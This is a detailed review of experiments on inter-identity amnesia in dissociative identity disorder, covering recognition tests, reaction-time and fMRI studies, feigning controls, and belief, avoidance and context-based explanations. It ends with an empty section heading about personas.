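A listener who repeats a story about feeding ducks in the first person still hasn't lived through it. In a second study with participants from the same groups, Marsh and colleagues had identities A and B perform tasks instead. In one set, the participant first silenced a mobile phone and put it beside a pot plant. She then found a pamphlet inside a book, copied a circle, triangle and square from a loose sheet, coloured them in, wrote her first name and birthday beneath two of them, and spent 15 seconds picturing a memory that the shapes brought to mind. In the other set, she traced a dog,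 filled three cups with water to different levels, folded a paper finger pointer and used it to point at photographs of five celebrities, whom she named and ranked.

About ten minutes after the tasks, the researcher asked A what she could recall, and gave the recognition test after 20 minutes. The test mixed questions about things that had happened, such as "Did you colour in the shapes?", with an equal number about things that had not, such as painting over the lines.

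The 14 patients in this analysis recognised 79% of the tasks they had done as A and 38% of those they had done as B. The actors admitted to 3% of B's tasks. People who had done only the first set of tasks said yes to 10% of the second set, and people who had done both sets recognised 95% of the second. The patients' average d′ for B's tasks was 1.06, almost the same as for B's story, and their hit rates again had a standard deviation of 36 points.

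In free recall, patients described 29% of A's tasks and 13% of B's, while the actors recalled none of B's. The difference between the patients' two scores and the difference between patients and actors both fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The remember and know figures are less useful here than in the story study. People who had done both sets recognised 95% of the second set, but the labels reported for them add up to only 62%.

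These were real events, and some resemble what patients say they forget in daily life. For example, someone with complete amnesia for B's tasks might later find the paper pointer and have no idea who made it. The two studies agree, which is encouraging, but mostly the same people took part in both, so the studies don't independently confirm each other. An unremarkable quarter of an hour in a laboratory is also very different from the periods of life that some patients cannot account for.

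### Exclusions, actors and generally poor memory

Marsh and colleagues excluded seven of their 19 patients from the story analysis. One did not finish, three could not switch between identities, and three reported interference from a third identity. These are good reasons to exclude someone from an experiment on switching, but the results describe only patients who can switch on request without interference from other identities. It is hard to guess whether the excluded patients would have shown more transfer or less, because an interfering identity could bring memories along or disrupt them.

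Twelve people are also too few to show whether patients fall into types. The wide spread in their scores could mean that some have amnesia on such a test and others do not, but checking this would require testing many more patients more than once to see whether the same individuals score high each time.

Patients' poorer memory in general partly explains why they recognised so much less of the second story than people who had heard both. They recognised only 67% of their own story, compared with 83% to 86% in the other groups. They also rated both stories as more upsetting than others did, although the content was meant to be neutral. But neither fact explains why they recognised about half as much of B's story as of A's, since they found the two about equally upsetting. The order of the stories does not explain it either, because B's story was the more recent and people who had heard both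 recalled slightly more of the second. Something about the switch, or about what patients believed or were willing to say after it, reduced their scores.

The main evidence against deliberate pretence in these studies is the comparison with actors, who feigned amnesia in the simplest way, by denying nearly everything. Patients as a group did not do this. Marsh and colleagues argue that recognising a third of B's story is inconsistent with feigning as the actors practised it. They also concede that the overall patterns were too similar to determine whether patients were unable to reach the material, were feigning or reported amnesia for some other reason. The corrected spread of scores weakens the argument against feigning, because a few patients may have scored close to zero, and a score that low could come from an actor, a person with real amnesia or someone who never heard the story.

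The actors also do not represent everyone who might feign amnesia. They were about ten years younger than the patients, had known their second identity for two weeks at most and were competing for a prize. Marsh and colleagues suggest testing people who are especially prone to fantasy. The researcher could not reliably tell the actors from patients by their apparent amnesia, mood, posture or voice, though in the second study she rated the actors as more likely to be feigning. Boysen and VanBergen, in *Simulation of multiple personalities*, reviewed 20 studies that compared diagnosed with simulated DID and found several differences, including some in symptoms, that had held up in more than one study. These are evidence that instructed feigners do not reproduce the whole disorder, but a patient can have symptoms that actors fail to imitate and still be mistaken about her memory.

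As a group, the patients showed partial transfer. They recognised more of B's story than people who had never heard it, but less than they recognised of A's, which fits neither complete amnesia nor complete access. The 2006 experiment gives a reason to treat 35% as a minimum, because its multiple-choice test showed that patients used what they knew to choose wrong answers. In a yes-or-no test, a patient who recognises a sentence and rejects it gets the same score as someone who has never heard it, so A may have known more of B's story than her answers showed.

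## Reaction times and brain activity for personal information

A patient who says she doesn't recognise a sentence may take a fraction of a second longer to answer if she does recognise it than if it is new to her. Psychologists use such delays, and changes in brain activity, to look for knowledge that a person denies having. Researchers have also used these measures to test patients on personal details and words about trauma, which mean more to them than test material such as a story about feeding ducks.

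### The concealed information test

The concealed information test comes from research on detecting guilt that David Lykken published in 1959, which measured the skin's electrical response. Suppose a thief has taken a ring. An examiner reads out "watch", "necklace", "ring" and "bracelet". An innocent suspect has no reason to react to any item more than the others, but the thief tends to react most to "ring", whatever he says. The test compares a person's reactions to the different items, so it does not matter if someone is nervous or slow in general.

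In the version that uses reaction times, participants first memorise a few words, called targets. They then see a series of words and press "yes" for targets and "no" for everything else. A few of the other words have a personal meaning. These attract attention, much as people notice their own name across a noisy room, and recognising them creates an urge to press "yes" that takes time to overcome. Without the targets, participants could press "no" every time without reading the words.

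Allen and Movius (2000), in *The objective assessment of amnesia in dissociative identity disorder using event-related potentials*, looked for recognition in brain activity as well as behaviour. An event-related potential is the brain's average electrical response to one type of stimulus, taken over many presentations because a single response is too faint to pick out from other brain activity. Identity A learned some words, which the researchers then showed to identity B. If B had no access to A's words, they should have produced the same response as any other new words. In all four patients, both the brain responses and the behavioural measures were consistent with B recognising A's words.

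Allen and Movius assessed each patient separately, so their results could not hide a patient with nearly complete amnesia in a group average, as the later story experiment may have done. They found no such patient, but four people are too few to show that none exist, and they warned against generalising to everyone with the disorder. They also thought their results gave reason to question whether patients' reports were true, but a brain response to a familiar word does not show that the person was aware of recognising it.

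### Personal details that one identity denied knowing

Allen and Movius used words that patients had learned for the experiment. The two earlier case studies concerned personal memories but relied on what the identities reported. In one, Bryant (1995) described a 31-year-old patient whose main identity reported no memories of abuse, while a nine-year-old identity reported the abuse but no memories of the recent past. In 2012, Huntjens and colleagues used the concealed information test to check such reports in a larger group.

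Eleven women with DID took part, and each chose two identities. One knew about a traumatic past (the "trauma identity") and the other reported no memory of it (the "amnesic identity"). The trauma identity answered 20 questions about herself, such as the names of her best friends, her primary school and her favourite food, hobby and band. After a switch, the amnesic identity answered the same questions about herself. She then tried to answer them about the trauma identity, without help from other identities, and could leave blank anything she did not know.

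A week later, the amnesic identity rated the words for the test on how personally relevant they were. She took the test itself a week after that. The researchers chose three categories for each patient, such as food, hobby and music, and she memorised a target for each, for example "pancakes", "painting" and "Queen". Words then appeared one at a time, and she had 800 milliseconds to respond before a "TOO SLOW" message came up. Apart from the targets, the words were of three types, and the correct response to all of them was "no":

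- details that the amnesic identity had given about herself;
- details that the trauma identity had given about herself;
- irrelevant words that did not resemble any of these details.

If the amnesic identity did not know the trauma identity's details, she should have rejected them as quickly as irrelevant words. If she recognised those details, she should have rejected them more slowly, as with her own details. Her own details also served as a check that the test worked.

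Twenty-seven women without the disorder took the test as themselves. They had no second identity, so they saw extra irrelevant words in place of its details. Another 24 participants, the feigning controls, were amateur actors with an average of almost 14 years' experience who invented a trauma identity and an amnesic one. The researchers explained to them how the test worked and told them to respond to the trauma identity's details at the same speed as to irrelevant words.

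The researchers excluded one patient who had found switching on request too strenuous and another who did not report amnesia for the other identity's answers, which left nine patients in the analysis. They also excluded one actor who had misunderstood the instructions. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| | Patients | Ordinary controls | Feigning controls |
|---|---|---|---|
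| Irrelevant words | 461.5 | 448.8 | 470.7 |
| Trauma identity's details | 487.4 | 451.9 (extra irrelevant words) | 496.5 |
| Own details | 491.1 | 480.4 | 525.1 |

Patients took about 26 milliseconds longer to reject the trauma identity's details than to reject irrelevant words. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. The ordinary controls, for whom the corresponding words meant nothing, were only 3 milliseconds slower. Having seen the details in the rating session cannot explain the patients' delay, because they had rated the irrelevant words too.

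The feigning controls also slowed by 26 milliseconds, even though they knew that a delay would give them away. Patients and feigners look the same on this comparison, so the test cannot show whether a patient is feigning. But the feigners' failure to avoid the delay shows how hard it is for someone who knows the details to respond like someone who doesn't. The patients' delay is therefore good evidence that the information had crossed between identities.

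It is less certain how fully the information had crossed between identities. Huntjens and colleagues describe patients' response times for the two identities' details as indistinguishable, and the averages were only 4 milliseconds apart. However, the patients' own details did not slow them reliably. The average delay was 30 milliseconds, but it varied so much between patients that a delay this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. With so much variation, results from nine patients cannot show that the trauma identity's details were as familiar as their own. The delay for the trauma identity's details averaged 26 milliseconds, and the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 27, so one or two of the nine patients may not have slowed at all.

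The delay could also be an implicit effect. Huntjens and colleagues reply that patients would then have felt some familiarity when they rated the words, and would have rated the trauma identity's details higher than the irrelevant words. The trauma identity's details averaged 3.7 on a nine-point scale and the irrelevant words 2.6, compared with 7.6 for the patients' own details. The researchers treated the gap between 3.7 and 2.6 as no difference because it had about a 10% probability of arising by chance. Yet they accepted the delay for patients' own details, which had the same probability, as confirmation that the test was sensitive. The ratings therefore don't rule out a vague sense of familiarity. Patients might also have found a word familiar without considering it relevant to themselves.

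The details were facts rather than memories of events. A woman can know the name of her primary school without remembering a single day there, so recognising the name does not show that she could recollect what another identity experienced. The questions were not about traumatic events either.

### Trauma words from another identity

Researchers in a Dutch brain-imaging project used material more closely related to trauma, choosing words to suit each patient's own history. In *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved*, Dimitrova, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) tested 14 patients, 16 feigning controls and 16 healthy controls. The patients took part in a "trauma-avoidant" identity, which often reports amnesia for traumatic memories. They judged whether each word was relevant to themselves while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured their brain activity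 through changes in blood oxygen.

All the words were about trauma, but only some were about the patient's own. To give an invented example, the avoidant identity might have supplied "hospital" and the trauma-related identity "cellar", while "earthquake" was unrelated to the patient's life. If the avoidant identity had no access to the other's memories, "cellar" should have had the same effect as "earthquake". Instead, response times did not differ between the two identities' words, and responses to the trauma-related identity's words were faster than responses to words with no personal relevance.

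This is evidence of transfer, although personal words sped up responses here and slowed them in the concealed information test, probably because the tasks differed. In the earlier test, patients had to press "no" for a word they recognised. In the scanner, they only had to judge a word's relevance, which may be easier when it has an obvious personal meaning.

*Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026), a review that considers the disorder insufficiently validated, lists Dimitrova and colleagues' study among the experiments that did not confirm amnesia. Dimitrova and colleagues propose replacing the term "inter-identity amnesia" with "inter-identity avoidance", partly because of the brain scans. The trauma-related identity's words produced more activity in patients' frontal and parietal regions and less in the anterior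 cingulate cortex, which they interpret as increased control over knowledge about trauma.

### The same words with a different question

If patients have to control their response to a trauma word when they think about its meaning, they might react differently when the task gives them no reason to think about the meaning. *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* (Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) compared these two situations in 56 people: 14 patients, 14 feigning controls, 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 14 healthy controls. The patients and feigning controls took part in both a trauma-avoidant and a trauma-related identity.

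In some blocks, participants judged whether a word was relevant to themselves. In others, they saw the same words, some with one letter capitalized, as in "asSault", and only had to say whether there was a capital. The words were personally relevant trauma words, other trauma words, and neutral words. If a word's meaning distracts people from its letters, they should take longer to find the capital.

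Participants took longer to judge whether a word was relevant to their lives than to look for a capital letter, which is unsurprising because the judgment is harder. Patients were slower than the other groups. Comparing personally relevant trauma words with other trauma words is more informative. Across all groups, people were slightly slower on the relevant words, but within groups the difference was significant only for the combined healthy and post-traumatic stress controls, not for patients. The response times are therefore not clear evidence that the personal relevance of trauma words slowed patients.

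The capital-letter task drew attention away from each word's meaning but did not hide the word, which could stay on the screen for up to five seconds, long enough for anyone to read it. Strouza and colleagues nonetheless call the task "covert" and describe the processing as subconscious. The study also had no separate category for words from the other identity, so it shows how patients respond to personal words but provides only indirect evidence about memory transfer.

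The patients' slowness is also hard to interpret. When Strouza and colleagues describe their method, they take slower responses as a sign of more mental processing and faster ones as a sign of less processing and of avoidance. But in their conclusions, they cite slower responses as support for avoidance. Reaction times are weak evidence of avoidance if both faster and slower responses can count as signs of it.

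An experiment from the same project that used no personal material suggests another reason for caution. In *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* (Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), participants did a standard memory task, responding whenever an item matched one shown a set number of steps earlier. Patients responded about 76 milliseconds more slowly in their trauma-related identity than in their neutral one, and controls feigning the same change slowed by 77 milliseconds. Only the patients missed significantly more targets in the trauma-related identity. Slow responses can therefore come from taking on a role, or from difficulty with a task, even when there is no memory to avoid.

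The three imaging studies are probably not independent evidence. Each had 14 patients from the same project, so they likely tested many of the same women. Roepke and colleagues similarly complain that many publications in the field draw on the same samples of 11 or 32 patients. Strouza and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could be considered small, but reply that it is similar in size to others in the field, that choosing words for each person partly makes up for it, and that their findings agree with earlier work. Agreement with Dimitrova's results adds little support if the patients were the same.

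### What extra brain activity can mean

Strouza and colleagues found that patients had more frontal and parietal activity during the relevance task than during the capital-letter task. They had expected the reverse, especially in frontal regions, and attribute the result to control over trauma-related knowledge. Where patients differed from the other groups, though, they mostly showed less activity, in frontal, occipital and temporal areas.

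Frontal and parietal regions also support attention and working memory, as Strouza and colleagues point out. More activity there is a reasonable sign of mental effort, but the effort could go into keeping a memory out of mind, searching for one, choosing an answer or staying calm. Nor does it show whether a patient was unable to remember or was avoiding it. Reaction times have a similar limit, since a delay can reveal recognition without showing that the patient consciously remembered anything. (Probes that read information from a language model's activations raise a related problem.)

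The statistical thresholds add to the uncertainty. fMRI software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of P < 0.005, about 250 would pass by chance even if the experiment had no effect. Researchers usually apply a correction that keeps the probability of any false positive in the whole brain below 5%. Strouza and colleagues did this, but they also reported regions of at least eight voxels that passed only the uncorrected threshold of 0.005. The size requirement removes isolated false positives but not all false clusters, because activity in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together.

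Strouza and colleagues call the looser threshold exploratory and cite earlier work that used it, including Dimitrova's 2024 study. Vissia and colleagues also reported uncorrected results. Reporting such results can be a sensible way to find regions worth testing again, but each study made many comparisons between groups, identities and conditions, so some regions that passed only the looser threshold may be false positives.

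### The search for a sign of amnesia in the brain

A brain scan would be most useful if it could distinguish people who cannot retrieve a memory from people who are pretending. Some evidence that it might comes from dissociative amnesia, a disorder in which people lose memories of their past without necessarily having separate identities. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes two patients who had lost personal memories but performed normally on tests of language, attention and new learning. After one patient recovered, Kikuchi and colleagues asked that patient to feign amnesia for faces the patient had earlier forgotten. During the real amnesia, part of the right prefrontal cortex had been more active and the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had been less active. Neither change appeared when the patient feigned amnesia, but activity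 increased in other frontal areas.

This comparison is unusually close because the same person first had amnesia and later feigned it. But it is a single case, and someone who feigns amnesia on request after recovering may not resemble someone who has feigned it for years. The researchers call for larger samples with suitable control groups. Their patients also had a different disorder, so the result makes it more plausible that the brain can block retrieval in this way, but does not show that this happens between identities.

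The wider literature is much less consistent. *The neuroscience of dissociative amnesia and repressed memory* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 papers published before 2022. Nineteen linked the memory loss to the prefrontal cortex, but not to the same part of it. Fourteen mentioned the temporal cortex, six the hippocampus and four the parietal cortex. Otgaar and colleagues accept that differences in methods and tasks could explain some of this variation, but they object that most of the tasks did not require patients to retrieve events from their own lives. In one study, patients relaxed in the scanner. In others, they distinguished real words from invented ones or pressed a button when they heard a rare tone. Many of the studies also failed to rule out feigning or physical causes of memory loss.

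The Dutch experiments of 2024 and 2025 avoid some of these problems because they used personal words and included feigning controls. The group's earlier work on brain structure was more vulnerable to them. In *A neurostructural biomarker of dissociative amnesia*, Dimitrova, Dean and colleagues (2021) linked dissociative amnesia to a smaller volume of CA1, part of the hippocampus. They also found a connection with emotional neglect and said the findings needed confirmation.

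Huntjens, Otgaar and colleagues (2022), in *The elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia*, objected that the study had measured amnesia only with a questionnaire. A smaller CA1 might therefore be associated with reporting amnesia, whether or not the person can retrieve the memories. They added that the researchers had ignored about 15 publications with objective memory tests, which had found transfer between identities. In a reply with the same main title, the imaging researchers (Reinders, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2022) suggested that the criticism was "an overstated response to understated findings". The 2024 experiment used response times as well as patients' reports and, like the publications the critics had cited, found transfer between identities.

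## Why reported amnesia and test results differ

In 1993 the psychiatrist David Spiegel and two colleagues wrote that amnesia between identities implies separate memory stores that work independently. Huntjens and colleagues quoted this view in 2012 and concluded that their own results were inconsistent with it. Their conclusion seems right, at least for the material that researchers have tested. One identity would not slow down at the name of another's favourite food if only the other's store contained that information. Yet patients report that they remember nothing. They may be pretending, mistaken about their own memory, or avoiding knowledge that hurts, or the change of identity may take away the cues that recall depends on. More than one of these could be true of the same patient. For example, someone who has avoided a memory for years might come to believe that she doesn't have it.

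### Deliberate feigning

Feigning would explain, without any special theory of memory, why patients slowed down as much as instructed feigners in the concealed information test, and why patients in the 2006 multiple-choice experiment scored worse than people who were guessing. A patient whose diagnosis depends on amnesia might fear that her therapist will doubt her if she admits to a memory, so she could have a motive to feign even without seeking money or an excuse in court.

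The main difficulty with the view that patients are playing a part is that, as a group, they did not behave like people told to feign amnesia. They differed both in how much they admitted to recognising and in which wrong answers they chose. If instructed feigners are a poor model of somebody who has played a part for years, then their similarities to patients are also weaker evidence for that view.

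In *Identity state‐dependent self‐relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words*, Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) asked 13 patients, 11 actors and a comparison group of 22 people to rate 278 Dutch words, first for how relevant each word was to themselves, from 0 to 2, and then for how negative it was, from 0 to 4. About six weeks later, everyone rated a selection of the words again. On average, patients rated their personal trauma words about a quarter of a point more relevant than the actors rated theirs. Strouza and colleagues conclude from this and earlier work that the disorder does not involve simulation.

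The ratings only weakly support such a broad conclusion. The actors were inventing a past, and a woman who was really abused would presumably find words about abuse more relevant than they did, whether or not her amnesia was genuine. The study gives some reason to think that patients' distress is real, but it did not test memory, so it cannot show whether they remember what another identity learned.

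Feigning therefore remains possible, and group averages could hide a few patients who do it. But each result that fits feigning also fits at least one explanation in which the patient is honest.

### A mistaken belief about one's own memory

In her thesis, Huntjens proposed that patients retrieve memories normally but then misjudge them. Suppose B sees the word "carrot" and remembers learning it. She is convinced that she and A have separate memories, so she concludes that this one must be A's and does not use it. She answers no and believes she is telling the truth. In a multiple-choice test, she would reject the right answer because it seems to belong to somebody else, so she would score worse than someone who knew nothing.

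Metamemory is people's knowledge and beliefs about their own memory. Marsh and colleagues also consider that a metamemory problem could act earlier, by stopping the patient from searching their memory at all. Most people wouldn't search their memory either if asked what they had eaten at a wedding they were sure they had missed.

This explanation fits more of the evidence than feigning does. It is consistent with A's words interfering with B's learning, because a memory can interfere no matter whose B thinks it is. It also explains why patients choose their wrong answers less carefully than people who are trying to deceive.

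Huntjens, Rijkeboer and Arntz (2020), in *Schematherapy in DID*, used the same idea to answer an argument that the divisions between identities are real. In earlier experiments by Reinders's group, patients listened to recorded descriptions of traumatic events from their own lives. Their feelings, bodily responses and brain activity differed between identities, and more so than in people feigning the disorder. Ellert Nijenhuis, a psychologist who worked on those experiments, and his colleagues said these reactions depended on memory. Huntjens and colleagues objected that the patients had only listened. The researchers had not asked them to remember anything and could not check whether they did.

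They compared the experiments with a 2004 study of people who believed that space aliens had abducted them. Those people reacted more strongly to recordings about their abduction than to neutral ones, and about as strongly as patients with post-traumatic stress disorder do to recordings of real traumas. A sincere belief can evidently produce a strong bodily response. The study therefore shows that differences in response between identities are poor evidence about memory, although it cannot show that beliefs produced those differences.

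One of Huntjens's results does not fit this explanation well. If B rejects A's words because they seem to be A's, she should easily identify them as A's when asked. In the word-list experiment, however, patients tended to assign A's words to B's list. They may have accepted the words that did not seem to be A's and rejected the rest, but then the belief explains only the words they rejected.

A more general weakness is that researchers have mostly inferred the belief from the gap it is meant to explain. They can conclude that B's memory is intact if she does well on a test, and that her beliefs interfered if she does badly. A stricter test would be to change what patients believe about their memory and check whether they then remember more.

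### Avoidance of painful knowledge

Reinders and colleagues trace their explanation to the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who proposed in 1904 that identities committed to daily life may develop a phobia of traumatic memories. A patient may recall that a trauma happened but believe it has nothing to do with her, and suppress her emotional response to it. Reinders and colleagues think different identities remember traumatic experiences "to different degrees and in different ways", and deny thinking that such memories disappear from consciousness altogether.

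If they are right, the knowledge should still affect the patient while she avoids it. In *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved*, Dimitrova and colleagues found that a trauma-avoidant identity responded as quickly to the other identity's trauma words as to her own. Ratings that Strouza and colleagues collected in 2023 suggest the same. Healthy women rated trauma words from their own lives as 1.2 points less negative than trauma words unrelated to them, but patients in their neutral identity showed no such difference. An identity that avoids a subject because it is painful might well keep rating the words as painful, whereas one with no access to the trauma would have less reason to.

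Avoidance explains the results for neutral material less well. Patients recognised fewer of another identity's neutral words than of their own, although they had no need to avoid words such as the names of vegetables. They did no worse when the other identity's words were about abuse.

Reinders and colleagues could answer that a patient avoids whatever comes from the traumatised identity, painful or not. This is plausible, since a person who fears dogs may also avoid a street where a dog lives. But the patient would then be avoiding a memory because it seems to belong to another identity, which is very close to what Huntjens proposed.

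The two sides' views overlap. Critics of the brain-structure study suggested that reports of amnesia come from dysfunctional beliefs about the self and memory, and Reinders and colleagues replied that the critics seemed to be coming to agree with them. In the treatment that Huntjens helped to develop, therapists accept a patient's experience of amnesia as real "without assuming fixed compartmentalization", and Bachrach and Huntjens call avoidance a central feature of the disorder. The two sides still disagree, partly about whether a patient ignores a memory because she thinks it isn't hers or decides it isn't hers because she cannot bear it.

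Treatment could help show whether the belief or the fear comes first. If the belief comes first, correcting it should improve memory even for word lists. If fear comes first, making the trauma easier to face should improve memory for the trauma and change little else. Onderzoek met Mensen's *Identity fragmentation in patients with Dissociative Disorders*, an entry in a Dutch register of medical research, describes a study that measures both metamemory beliefs and avoidance of unpleasant experiences. Measuring both in the same patients would at least show which is more closely related to their other symptoms.

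Avoidance may also reduce memory without any division between identities. Huntjens, Wessel and colleagues (2014), in *Autobiographical Memory Specificity in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, note that people with depression or trauma-related disorders, when asked for a specific event, often give a category instead, such as "every time I visited my grandparents". Researchers generally attribute this to a mixture of avoidance, rumination and poor control over thinking. A patient with DID may have the same difficulty for the same reasons, so not every gap in her memory is evidence of a barrier between identities.

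### Recall that depends on context

People often remember something more easily in the place or mood in which they learned it. Williams (2025), in *The Context-Dependency Model*, a master's thesis at Macquarie University, proposes that a switch of identity is an abrupt change of internal context. On this view, B fails to recall what A learned because B's current state provides few of the cues that were present when A learned it. The memory is still in her brain, and she is not avoiding it.

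Williams tested the idea with computer simulations built on MINERVA 2, a model of memory that the psychologist Douglas Hintzman described in 1984. Bull, Wong and Reichle, in *Oscillating Echoes* (2025), set out how the standard model works. It stores each experience as a separate trace, which is a row of features. A feature is +1 if it was present, −1 if it was absent and 0 if it is unknown. To retrieve anything, the model compares a cue with every trace at once. The similarity between the cue and a trace is

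S = (P₁T₁ + P₂T₂ + … + PₙTₙ) / N

P₁ is the first feature of the cue, T₁ is the first feature of the trace, and so on. N is the number of relevant features, meaning those that are not 0 in both. A feature that matches adds 1 to the sum, and one that conflicts subtracts 1, so S runs from −1 to +1. The trace then becomes active to the degree

A = S³

Cubing the similarity keeps its sign but weakens poor matches much more than good ones. A similarity of 0.9 gives an activation of 0.73, while a similarity of 0.3 gives 0.03.

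Suppose a trace has ten features for a word and ten for the context in which A learned it, and the model stored all twenty perfectly. In free recall, nobody supplies the word, so the cue contains only the context. If A is still present, the ten context features match and the ten word features contribute nothing. The similarity is 10/20, or 0.5, and the activation is 0.5³, or 0.125.

After a complete change of context, the new features are unrelated to the old ones. Each can take only two values, so on average five match by chance and five conflict. These cancel out, so similarity and activation are both 0.

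In a recognition test, the experimenter shows the word, so the cue also contains the word features. With A present, all twenty features match and the activation is 1. After the switch, the word contributes 10 and the context 0, so the similarity is 10/20 and the activation is 0.125.

The table adds an intermediate case, in which eight context features match and two conflict.

| Context features that match | Activation in recall | Activation in recognition |
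|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 (same identity) | 0.125 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.027 | 0.512 |
| 5 of 10 (unrelated context) | 0 | 0.125 |

To produce a word in recall, the model adds up its traces, weighting each by its activation. After the switch, A's trace has a weight of 0, while the traces B formed in her own context have 0.125 each, so B recalls her own list and none of A's. For recognition, the model measures familiarity by total activation. A's word adds 0.125 to that total, which an entirely new word would not. Whether B says yes depends on how familiar a word has to seem before she accepts it.

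Recall can thus fail while recognition survives, even though the identities in the model share one store and differ only in their contexts. This result depends on how a switch changes the context. If a switch reversed all ten context features, they would cancel the ten word features, and recognition would also fall to 0.

Williams's thesis uses an extension of MINERVA 2 called the reconstructive theory of self, which adds longer-lasting representations of the autobiographical self. Erik Reichle, one of Williams's supervisors, had published the theory with Simon Boag in 2024. The simulations reproduced impaired recall with intact recognition and allowed for more than two identities.

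Two further sets of simulations failed. One concerned semantic memory, or general knowledge, such as the capital of France. Patients usually keep this knowledge when they switch identities, and a complete model would have to reproduce that. The other concerned the difference between one-way and two-way amnesia.

The formula for S suggests why one-way amnesia is hard to explain with a model of this type. The similarity between A's context and B's is the same whichever is the cue, so a mismatch that keeps B from A's memories should keep A from B's to the same extent. One-way amnesia would require some other difference between the two identities, such as how richly each stores what happens to her.

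The evidence from patients also does not clearly show the pattern that Williams set out to explain. The thesis describes recognition across identities as intact, but in most experiments patients recognised less of another identity's material than of their own. The basic model correctly predicts this weaker recognition after a switch. It also predicts that recall should suffer more than recognition, which is less certain. By Marsh and colleagues' corrected figures, patients recalled 40% as much of the other identity's story as of their own and recognised 52% as much, which is not a large difference. When patients performed tasks instead of hearing stories, the figures were 45% and 48%. With 12 to 14 patients, these experiments could easily have missed a real difference, but they provide little evidence of one.

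The context account explains some results that seem to contradict it. In the interference experiment, B recalled fewer animals because A had learned other animals, which should not have happened if a change of context hid A's list completely. But anyone trying to think of animals has the idea of an animal in mind. That idea matches part of every animal on A's list, so it still works as a cue in an unrelated context.

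Scores below the level of guessing are a more serious problem for Williams's account. In the worked example, the right answer in a multiple-choice test has an activation of 0.125 and an unfamiliar wrong answer has 0, so B should choose the right answer more often than a guesser, or equally often if the activation is too weak to notice. To explain the 2006 result, Williams's account needs a further step in which the patient distrusts or rejects what seems familiar. The belief explanation already includes such a step, so the two may work better together.

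### More than one model of the self

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who describes himself as far from an expert on DID, has proposed that the obstacle is the patient's idea of who she is. In his view, the brain builds simplified models of everything it has to predict, including itself. Most people's self-model contains a single inner "me" that does the thinking and deciding, and it remains the same "me" whether happy or angry. Byrnes suggests that very strong emotions can stretch this concept so far that several separate selves fit a person's experience better. Culture and therapists can make people more likely to understand themselves this way, and doing so need not involve any pretence.

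Amnesia follows from how the brain stores personal memories. If B saw a dog yesterday, the memory is of "myself, as B, seeing a dog". To recall it, A would have to think of herself as B. Byrnes holds that the two self-concepts are incompatible, so each blocks the other while active, much as it is hard to remember one tune while humming another. The dog can still look familiar to A, because familiarity does not involve a self.

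He sees a mild form of this in ordinary life. Someone furious with their parents remembers past injuries and forgets yesterday's kindness. In most people, the effect is limited because the angry self and the grateful self are versions of one person.

Byrnes's account resembles Williams's, but they differ over what a strong reminder should do. In Williams's account, A lacks cues, so showing her a picture of the dog should help. In Byrnes's account, A's sense of self suppresses the memory, so the picture may instead set off a conflict. Byrnes uses this conflict to explain scores below chance. He suggests that it briefly confuses A, who takes the confusion as a sign that "dog" is the wrong answer, though he says he is especially unsure about this part.

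He also expects amnesia to be greater for memories that involve the self. The experiments give a hint of this. Huntjens's patients had a smaller relative loss for another identity's neutral words than Marsh's patients had for first-person stories or things they had done. The comparison is rough because the patients, delays and tests all differed. Byrnes also knew of several of the main experiments when he wrote, so their agreement with his account doesn't independently test it.

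### Subjective amnesia or avoidance

If patients' memory is better than they believe, the word "amnesia" in the diagnosis may be misleading, so Huntjens and colleagues want the criterion to describe the amnesia as subjective, while Dimitrova and colleagues prefer the term "inter-identity avoidance". The wording already varies. Roepke and colleagues report that in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, patients "typically" have amnesia from one state to another, which suggests that it is common but not essential.

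"Subjective amnesia" is the safer of the two proposed terms because clinicians could use it without deciding whether the cause is a mistaken belief, avoidance or missing cues. "Avoidance" would make one disputed explanation part of the diagnosis, and that explanation doesn't fit well with the results for neutral words.

Amnesia still matters if it is subjective. Reinders and colleagues argue that the disabling symptoms patients report are at the core of any psychiatric disorder. In their view, a patient who reports no memory of a week needs treatment whatever a reaction-time test shows. Huntjens would probably agree, since the therapy she helped develop begins by taking the experience seriously.

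Reinders and colleagues go further and doubt that objective tests of memory exist. They argue that psychological data always depend on a person's inner state, and that earlier papers did not report whether the researchers in the room were blind to the tasks. Blinding is a fair demand, but it would be hard for an experimenter to accidentally slow a patient by 26 milliseconds on some words and not on others. The objection about inner states is too broad, because it would apply equally to the response times the imaging group relied on in 2024.

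A stronger argument from clinicians who accept the reports of amnesia is that laboratory tasks may miss what happens in daily life. According to the 2020 letter by Huntjens and colleagues, Nijenhuis and his co-authors objected that patients in treatment who can switch in a controlled way may not represent naturally occurring amnesia, and that previous studies had tested skills or material unrelated to the patient. Strouza and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that most memory studies of the disorder had not used autobiographical knowledge.

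Huntjens and colleagues answered that all the patients they analysed had reported complete amnesia between the two identities. They added that the imaging group had tested a comparable sample, and that several experiments had used emotional or personal material. By their count, at least six independent laboratories had found transfer between identities. They knew of no methodologically sophisticated study that had found amnesia.

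This addresses the suggestion that the patients no longer had any amnesia to report, but it does not show that information would also transfer after a gap of several days at home. The transfer experiments also reveal little about how often patients are wrong about such gaps, since researchers rarely know what happened during them. To find out, they would have to test a patient on something she did during a gap that nobody had arranged, and check her answers against an independent record.

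The size of the effect in the laboratory is also disputed. Beker and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the transfer experiments in 2024. In *Does meta-analytic evidence support inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder?*, McNally and Huntjens (2025) criticized it and presented a corrected analysis.

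## Personas told that they do not know something

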